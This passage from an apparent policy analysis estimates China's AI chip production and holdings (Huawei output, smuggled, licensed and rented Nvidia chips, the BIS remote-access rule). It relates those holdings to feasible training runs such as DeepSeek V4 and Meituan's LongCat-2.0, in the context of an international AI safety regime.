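Forecasters have predicted Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's better than the number of chips it makes. The Council on Foreign Relations tested what it considered very aggressive assumptions of 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate at the time, but it matches Epoch AI's current estimate. The 2026 figure looks too high. The Council's projection that Huawei would make 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 has held up better.

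Patel and colleagues also came close for 2025, forecasting 805,000 chips. They expected production to fall in 2026 unless Huawei got more foreign HBM, because they thought CXMT could make only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Their forecast for Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's current estimate that CXMT and XMC supply enough for 240,000. But total production nearly doubled, because the stockpile of foreign HBM lasted longer than they expected and Huawei designed a chip that didn't need HBM. They had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models.

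Any forecast built on a single bottleneck could repeat their mistake. Engineers who can't get a part look for ways to do without it, usually by accepting a worse product, and a model that assumes a fixed design won't account for this.

IFP expected no Huawei chip to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved the training version of the Ascend 960 up to the first quarter of that year, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the chip arrives on time and performs as planned, IFP's date will have been about three quarters too late. IFP's expectation that Huawei would make 1% to 4% as much as American companies still looks reasonable.

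All of these comparisons are between older and newer estimates, because nobody outside the industry has an actual count. The newer estimates also aren't fully independent of each other. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, so the two would agree on those figures even if they were wrong.

### Could production grow faster?

CXMT is expanding faster than Patel and colleagues expected when they forecast 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Morgan Stanley now thinks CXMT could reach 500,000 by 2028, about 15% of the world's DRAM capacity, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Tom's Hardware counts three working factories, each with a capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month, and further projects that could take the company past 600,000. CXMT can afford these projects because it raised 66.6 billion yuan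 on the Shanghai stock market in July 2026 and made a profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year.

Most of this capacity is for ordinary memory, however. CXMT's share prospectus lists no HBM project. Its main business earns a gross margin of about 85%, so it may have little incentive to use wafers for HBM stacks that mostly fail. The government could push it to make HBM anyway. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a plan for data centres with 80% Chinese chips by 2028 and notes that limited chip output could hinder it. A plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM is due by the end of 2026. How CXMT uses its new wafers is probably the biggest unknown in any forecast for 2030.

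Smuggling would greatly increase Huawei's output only if the company smuggled enormous quantities of HBM. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese manufacturers supply to it. This would raise its output from 1 million to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's, but would require smuggling over $40 billion worth of memory in a year, which Epoch AI calls implausible. Legal sales could quickly end the shortage if a government lifted the HBM controls. Patel and colleagues say Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement of those controls and their enforcement.

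Huawei has already raised its output by making chips without HBM, and it could make more of them. These chips are best at processing the user's prompt, the first stage of running a model, because that stage does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched. Training-class chips still need HBM, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's plans through 2029 also show no sign of replacing HBM with slower memory across its product range. New methods that use less memory bandwidth could reduce the need for HBM, though they would also help Nvidia.

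The earlier launch of the Ascend 960 matters less than it sounds, because a better design adds to total computing power only to the extent that it gets more arithmetic out of the available memory. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up. Its chairman Eric Xu has said that capacity falls short of demand even inside China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

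Huawei's long-term plan for getting around SMIC's limits is to stack one layer of processor on another, which it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Much of the equipment for bonding the layers is outside the export controls, and Chinese companies have decades of experience in assembling chips. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reports in *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* that the first phone processor of this kind is in mass production and, by Huawei's figures, has 53.5% more transistors in a given area.

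AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they produce far more heat and their larger dies fail more often. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's earlier example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei's first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, so stacking can add little before then. Nvidia plans to stack denser silicon two years earlier, in 2028.

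China's own advanced lithography machines will probably also come too late, since Epoch AI doesn't expect them to be ready for production before 2030. SMIC can still expand production with older machines, which would give China more chips roughly like today's. Patel and colleagues note that China can import ASML machines capable of making chips like Huawei's, and that Chinese firms have stockpiled equipment ahead of new controls.

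### A small share can be a large amount

Epoch AI also worked out an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, compared with 1.4 million in an outside estimate it cites, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei might then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. The calculation is rough, and Epoch AI had to guess the speed and memory of a chip that Huawei hasn't described.

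At that level, SMIC might become the bottleneck. Making 12 to 18 million H100e would take as much silicon as 24 to 36 million of today's Ascend 950 chips, or 20 to 30 million if transistors are 20% denser. Even with the denser transistors, at 35 chips per wafer, SMIC would need to supply Huawei with roughly 50,000 to 70,000 wafers a month. Morgan Stanley forecasts only 50,000 a month for all of China's advanced production in 2030, according to index.vn. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 80,000 by 2027, but Huawei would still need most of that. Better chip designs or Huawei's own factories could ease the problem. Even so, 12 to 18 million looks more like an upper bound than a middle estimate.

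Epoch AI puts this output at 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output, which would be China's position in 2030 if Nvidia's output stayed flat for two years. If Nvidia instead kept growing at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026 to 2028, Huawei's share in 2030 would be 3% to 4%, about the same as now.

But in 2030 alone, Huawei would make chips with 12 to 18 million H100e of computing power, about as much as all the AI chips in the world had when Epoch AI introduced its sales database. Cottier and Bye estimate that the largest AI data centre in the world in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which they put at 81,000 H100e. Colossus 2 therefore has about 1.1 million H100e, and Huawei's output for 2030 would be 11 to 16 times that. Even if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would nearly match the capacity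 of Colossus 2. It would also be close to the 1.2 million H100e that ChinaTalk believes Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including foreign chips. With strict controls on exports, smuggling and rentals, it projects an American lead in 2030 of 17 to 1 if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. With looser controls, the lead is 5 to 1 with slow growth and 3 to 1 with fast growth. Anyone who expects China's share to stay negligible until 2030 is therefore assuming both strict controls and slow growth.

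The premise that Chinese chip output will stay small is sound for the next two years if "small" means a small share of world production. It is much weaker if it means that China will have few chips. A regime for safe conduct or a short pause can rely on China's share staying small, but prevention depends on how many chips China has, and by that measure the premise may already be failing.

It also matters whether one developer can get enough of these chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, since a single laboratory might be enough to match American capabilities. So far China has not concentrated its own chips much. Horinger, one of its largest AI sites, had used about 11% of the Ascend 910Cs sold by the spring of 2026. But DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs into one data centre, according to Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek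 ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor*. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026.

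## Counts of the chips China has bought, smuggled or rented

Huawei's output is only part of what Chinese developers can use. They also have Nvidia chips they bought while it was legal, smuggled chips, and rented time on chips in foreign data centres. Nobody has a reliable total, so analysts estimate the number from company accounts, court cases and guesses about the rest.

### A count of about 2.8 million H100e

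ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, adds up four sources of chips.

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
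| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies whose filings give a good idea of what they sold to China. Almost half of it comes from the H20. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of these chips, but they count as only 224,000 H100e because an H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the speed of Nvidia's H200. But the H20 has fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk the chip is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. The count therefore understates how useful these chips are for serving users.

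Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed computing power. Alibaba's T-Head comes next with 470,000 chips, which amount to only 70,500 H100e.

ChinaTalk ran Monte Carlo simulations for rentals and for smuggling in 2025. The analyst sets a range of plausible values for each unknown, such as the number of chips at a particular data centre. A computer picks a value for each at random, works out the total and repeats this 200,000 times. The middle result is the estimate, and the spread of results gives its range. The rental simulation starts with the clusters that Chinese companies use in South-East Asia, adds data centres elsewhere, and then scales up the total to allow for rentals that nobody has found.

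A simulation like this doesn't test whether the analyst's ranges were sensible. ChinaTalk raised its lower bound on smuggling after news broke of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, and the median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

The overall range, however, is probably too wide. Its ends are the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so the true total would reach either one only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a 90% range would be closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

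### The same number from the demand side

A second analyst worked separately from what China's AI services need. The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also arrives at 2.8 million H100e, in four steps:

1. Running models for users keeps about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. The largest single item is business use, which the analyst puts at 40% of the American level.
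2. About 55% of deployed chips are busy at any moment, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year, a figure scaled up from the one training run that DeepSeek disclosed in detail. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, they need another 128,000 H100e, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only 20% of all China's chips are in use at a given moment, because many are in transit, being installed or waiting for work. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

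The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the count by five. The 20% figure comes from conversations and commonly quoted ranges. The total would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes deployed chips that are idle and the 20% is supposed to allow for them again. Using only the chips at work in the last step (237,000 plus a yearly average of 34,000 for training) gives about 1.4 million. The close match between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

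A reader's comment under the supply-side article cites a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. This is lower than ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million without rentals, but an official count might well leave out smuggled chips.

### How much smuggling

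Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two models and gives a higher estimate for smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One model starts from cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other is based on a Bloomberg investigation into Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that seems to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Epoch AI discounts the cases because many of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion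 and corporate fraud, is that 25% of smuggling is detected, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The same cases imply eight times as much smuggling if the detection rate is 10% as they do if it is 80%. The model's median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

The other model estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. It builds on a 2024 estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With 2025 included, the model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because both inputs are so uncertain.

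Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 partly because it counts more chips and partly because those chips are more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. ChinaTalk rates a Blackwell B200 at about 2.5 times the performance of an H100.

Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was smuggled servers with as much computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e would have reached China through Malaysia. Trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, so the difference is supporting evidence at best.

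The higher median for smuggling would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 3 million H100e. The uncertainty about rentals is larger than this increase.

### Why one count gives 5% and another an eighth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk says China had access to more than an eighth. Both use a world total of about 20 million H100e, but they count different things. The 5% covers chips that Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sold to Chinese customers. It leaves out smuggled chips, the smaller Chinese designers and everything rented abroad. Adding these back one at a time, with ChinaTalk's numbers, closes most of the gap:

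| Chips counted | Running total, H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese designers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.85 million | 14% |

Rentals account for more of the difference than smuggling and the smaller designers combined. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, which makes sense for a database of owners but understates the computing power available to Chinese developers. The 9% for chips inside China is close to the 10% that Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data, though the 10% figure runs to mid-2026.

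The bloc's share is large whether compute is counted by owner or by location. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The United States received 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which relays Epoch AI's data, puts the American share at 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026. So the bloc's share of each year's chips has risen even as China's own production grew.

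Chips designed in China make up less than 5% of the world's stock. Companies in the bloc designed nearly all the rest, including most of what China uses. But a company can't attach new conditions to a chip it has already delivered, unless the buyer still needs something from the company. For a regime, it is therefore useful to divide China's 2.8 million H100e by location. The bloc has little control over the 1.8 million inside China, but it might be able to impose conditions on the 1 million abroad.

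### Licensed H200s in 2026

The American government could change these totals far more than smugglers can. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs to Chinese companies, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. An H200 counts as one H100e, since it mainly adds memory to the H100, so the approved chips have about as much computing power as all the Chinese-designed chips in ChinaTalk's count. Companies had asked for 3.4 million chips, more than China's entire estimated stock. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent got approval for all 150,000 chips it requested, while Alibaba got approval for 75,000 of roughly 950,000.

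In a post on The Substrate, Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000, and that most of this would be licensed H200s. The B300 is a Blackwell chip with about the same 8-bit speed as the B200, so his central figure is roughly 800,000 H100e. For H200s to make up most of that, China would have to acquire at least 400,000 of them. His forecast covers chips that China would own and excludes rentals.

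Far fewer seem to have arrived. None had been delivered by May, and a Commerce Department official told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H200) in the quarter ending on 25 October. Such sales in the previous quarter were under 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion. At roughly $25,000 a chip, sales over the two quarters amount to at most about 130,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped shipping Hopper products to China without saying why, and its forecast for the next quarter assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China.

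The Chinese government contributed to the shortfall by restricting H200 imports to push companies towards domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, several times what Nvidia appears to have sold to China under licence. Perhaps the buyers haven't paid yet, or the report is wrong. If the chips exist and Beijing lets them in, they would add a fifth to ChinaTalk's total almost immediately.

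Grunewald's overall forecast may still turn out about right, but for a different reason. It allowed for fewer than 400,000 H100e from all chips other than H200s, while Epoch AI now expects Huawei alone to make more than twice that in 2026.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies rented more computing power abroad because of how the United States wrote its export controls. A rule of October 2023 barred the export of advanced chips to a third country for a company headquartered in China. It didn't say whether this covered chips for a Malaysian data centre that rents computing time to such a company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In May 2026, before the new American rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described more than $21 billion of AI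 investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of the compute from this investment under contracts of five to seven years.

The amount of compute China rents is still very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e and estimates that the true figure is probably near the lower bound, if press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

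In November, ChinaTalk lowered its estimate of the rented share of China's compute from more than a third to about a fifth. It now estimates rentals at roughly 1.2 million H100e, which implies a total of about 6 million, double the April total. Huawei's 2026 output and the H200s Nvidia sold account for only about 1 million H100e of that increase, so much of the rest may come from changes to ChinaTalk's model. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

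Rented chips matter more for advanced training than their one-fifth share suggests, because they tend to be newer and in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that rentals make up a third of China's compute suitable for training the most advanced models. In April it had a different view, that the delay in sending data between China and the foreign sites probably ruled out large training runs there. A reader objected that distance shouldn't be much of a barrier. The objection seems right, because the chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with each other, not with the user in China. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips for six leading models. The developers could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

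Rented compute both weakens and strengthens the case for leaving China out of a regime. Today it gives Chinese developers, whom the regime would not cover, more compute than China can supply. But the rented chips are in countries that want more American hardware, and often belong to companies that depend on it. A regime could order those companies to cut off Chinese customers. By the April count, that would reduce China's compute from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e, and the bloc could use the freed chips.

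The regime could also let Chinese companies keep renting chips abroad if the data centre's owner checks what they train. This would place part of Chinese AI development under the bloc's safety rules without a treaty. It would work only while Chinese companies preferred renting on those terms to using Huawei's chips, and a company could still do any work it wanted to hide in China. Cutting off access would not undo a finished training run, since the customer can copy the resulting model to China.

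### The American rule on remote access

BIS, the export control bureau, restricted rentals in a November 2026 rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count together towards it.

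The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. An owner who starts renting them out above the limit needs American permission. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), companies that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. A safety regime would need the same kind of information about customers.

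Several things could weaken the rule. BIS can grant licences case by case and hasn't said what factors it will consider. The rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, according to ChinaTalk, which expects BIS to clarify this. The exemption for recommendation systems could matter a lot in the Malaysian state of Johor, which has most of the known capacity for Chinese tenants. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites there, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance.

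The legal basis for banning these rentals is also open to challenge. BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have expanded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. A version passed the House, but Congress hasn't enacted one. BIS now says its 2023 rule prohibited the rentals all along. A data-centre company could cite BIS's earlier advice if it challenged the ban in court.

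The change in American policy has already affected some plans. BIS returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-East Asia, which would have roughly doubled the rented pool. In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. ChinaTalk estimates that every additional 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would gain the United States about six months.

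Six months could be useful for a short pause. The rule is much less useful for prevention, because its limit of about 760 H100s is far above the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

### How fast the stock ages

The chips already in China will matter less as some break down and newer chips elsewhere reduce their share of the world's total.

Newer chips matter much more over the next few years. If the world's stock grows at the rate Epoch AI finds for chip sales, the 1.8 million H100e inside China would fall from 9% of the total to under 4% after one year and 1.5% after two, not counting new Chinese chips. Nvidia's product range has turned over just as quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the H100 had dropped below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, less than four years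 after its announcement. The Vera Rubin generation then brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

Physical wear is slower. ChinaTalk's total includes burnt-out chips, so it is somewhat too high. If a hypothetical 10% of chips failed each year, 73% would still work after three years. Most of China's stock is also fairly new, since the A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought legally up to 2023 make up only about 8% of it. Smuggled chips may wear out sooner because Nvidia won't service them, though other engineers might learn to repair them.

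Old chips also use more electricity than new ones for the same work, which gives owners a reason to replace them where power is scarce. China has plenty of power and few replacement chips, so its companies would probably keep running chips that an American company would retire.

China's falling share of chips helps a regime for safe conduct but not one for prevention, which depends on how many working chips China has. A long pause could reverse the trend. The share is falling because the bloc keeps adding chips, so it would rise if a pause stopped that growth while Huawei kept producing.

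## What a developer could train with China's compute

A few per cent of the world's AI chips can be enough for a very large training run. The size of a run in FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the developer gets in practice (the utilisation), and the length of the run.

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a developer gets 30% of that for 90 days, each H100e contributes about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table applies this figure to Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output and to ChinaTalk's April count of the chips that Chinese companies can use.

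| Chips | H100e | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 chips with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| All of Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| All chips inside China | 1.8 million | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Huawei's 2030 output, optimistic case | 12 to 18 million | 3 to 4 × 10²⁸ |

Some runs could be larger than this, because an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and developers can do part of their training in 8-bit. Huawei's 910C doesn't natively support 8-bit floating-point, so it doesn't get this speedup.

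### How this compares with frontier models

Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output could perform four times that much computation in 90 days. The chips with Chinese HBM could match Grok 4's training compute in about five and a half months.

Grok 4 is now an old model, and few estimates exist for its successors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, but that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. If Grok 4 was typical for its date and the trend continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 used 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about as much as all of Huawei's 2026 chips could perform in 90 days. Those chips won't all exist until the end of 2026, so a 90-day run on them would finish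 around April 2027. If the trend held until then, the largest runs would use 6 to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the Chinese run would be a quarter to a third of that size.

It is also a little unfair to compare every chip Huawei makes with a single American model. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which comes to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the same calculation. But OpenAI can't put all of its chips into one training run, because it also needs them for research and for its users, as a Chinese developer would.

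### DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek became famous for models it trained on American chips. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek's Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia's $5 trillion dominance?* reports that the company used Nvidia hardware for both V3 and R1 and claimed to have trained R1 in two months for $6 million. That figure actually covers the final training run of V3, which DeepSeek turned into R1. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, $6 million pays for about 2,000 chips for two months. If the chips were H800s running at 30% utilisation, the run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

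The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a later analysis that put DeepSeek's real cost closer to $1.6 billion. The earlier figure probably covers one finished training run at rental prices, while the later one covers the hardware and research behind it. According to the group, DeepSeek relied on a large number of chips that it bought just before the export controls took effect.

DeepSeek then tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. As described earlier, the attempt failed, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

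DeepSeek released its V4 series in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but only 49 billion are active, meaning the model uses them, for each token (a short piece of text). According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for V4-Pro. That is about three times the training compute of V3 and a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

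Accounts of which chips DeepSeek used for V4 conflict. Huawei said its chips were used for some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. NDTV Profit's *China's Meituan Trains 'Country's Largest' 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia Chips*, citing the South China Morning Post, says that for V4-Pro, DeepSeek used Chinese chips only to run the finished model. Two months before the release, a senior American official said DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek Trains AI on Nvidia Blackwell Chip Despite US Export Ban*. The official wouldn't say how the government knew.

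The best public evidence is Will DePue's study of model weights, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, from Unemployment Labs. A model's parameters start as random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive training. DePue recovered the traces and searched for the hardware setup that would reproduce them. For V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, he found a match with Blackwell and confirmed it on a physical chip. The match identifies the hardware that generated the starting values but doesn't prove that the same hardware did the training. Still, it would be odd to generate those values on scarce smuggled or rented chips and then train the model on different hardware.

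So Nvidia chips probably did most of the computing for V4. Huawei's claim can also be true if Ascends helped at a later stage. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions. Pre-training takes the most computing, while quite small Chinese clusters can handle post-training. A Huawei-led team claims to have post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*).

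### Models trained entirely on Chinese chips

In mid-June 2026, Shen wrote that nobody knew of a top Chinese model pre-trained on Chinese chips. On 30 June, Meituan, a food delivery company, released a model that it said it had pre-trained on Chinese chips.

Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* page describes a model almost the same size as V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb gives about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 Chinese chips and never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. In Meituan's own tests, the model beats GPT-5.5 on some programming benchmarks and trails it on several others.

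The claim about the chips rests on Meituan's word. The company didn't name its supplier, but it said it used Huawei's communication software, so the chips were probably Ascends. When the model came out, The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that it was hard to verify anything because the model wasn't yet available to download. Meituan has since published the weights, so someone could now try DePue's method on them.

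Those 50,000 chips may also have less computing power than 50,000 910Cs. Meituan said that each device had significantly less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB, and called memory the main bottleneck. A 910C has 128 GB, so the devices might instead be older 910Bs, which have 64 GB, or Meituan might be counting the two halves of each 910C separately. In either case, each device is worth roughly 0.38 H100e, and the cluster about 19,000 H100e.

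This allows a rough check on the 30% utilisation used in the calculation. Meituan says pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days", which implies at least 2 million. At full speed, devices like these would do about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, more than six times what the model seems to have needed. That suggests a utilisation of about 15% or less. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the rule of thumb leaves out the extra computation needed for very long texts. This estimate applies only if the chips were Ascends.

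Huawei's own engineers have done better on a smaller scale. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% utilisation while training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends, up from an initial 18.9% on about 4,000. Much of the lost time in a run like this is spent waiting for data from other chips, so the team kept more of the traffic inside each machine and overlapped the rest with computation. It also simulated around 10,000 model designs and picked one that suited the hardware.

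Chinese chips can reach 30% utilization, at least for developers who know the chips' internal design and can build the model around it. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that rate, it could process 11 trillion tokens in 90 days, a third as many as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

Meituan appears to have trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on chips that a bloc excluding China could not withhold today. The training run used 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A frontier-sized run on Chinese chips is still hypothetical.

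### Why one developer's run would be smaller

Nobody in China has 880,000 H100e of new Huawei chips to train on.

Half of those chips are 950PRs, which have no HBM. They may still be useful for training, because *Pangu Ultra MoE* says that training is usually limited by computation, not memory. But the chip Huawei sells for training is the 950DT. Leaving out the 950PRs reduces the 90-day run from 2 × 10²⁷ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

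The remaining chips go to many customers. DeepSeek has the largest known plan for a single site, with at least 160,000 950DTs, or 80,000 H100e. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* says that DeepSeek's chief executive told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that the Ascend 950 will be the core training hardware for DeepSeek's next model. If the whole cluster trained that model for 90 days at 30% utilisation, the run would use 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train Grok 4 and 18 times that used for V4-Pro.

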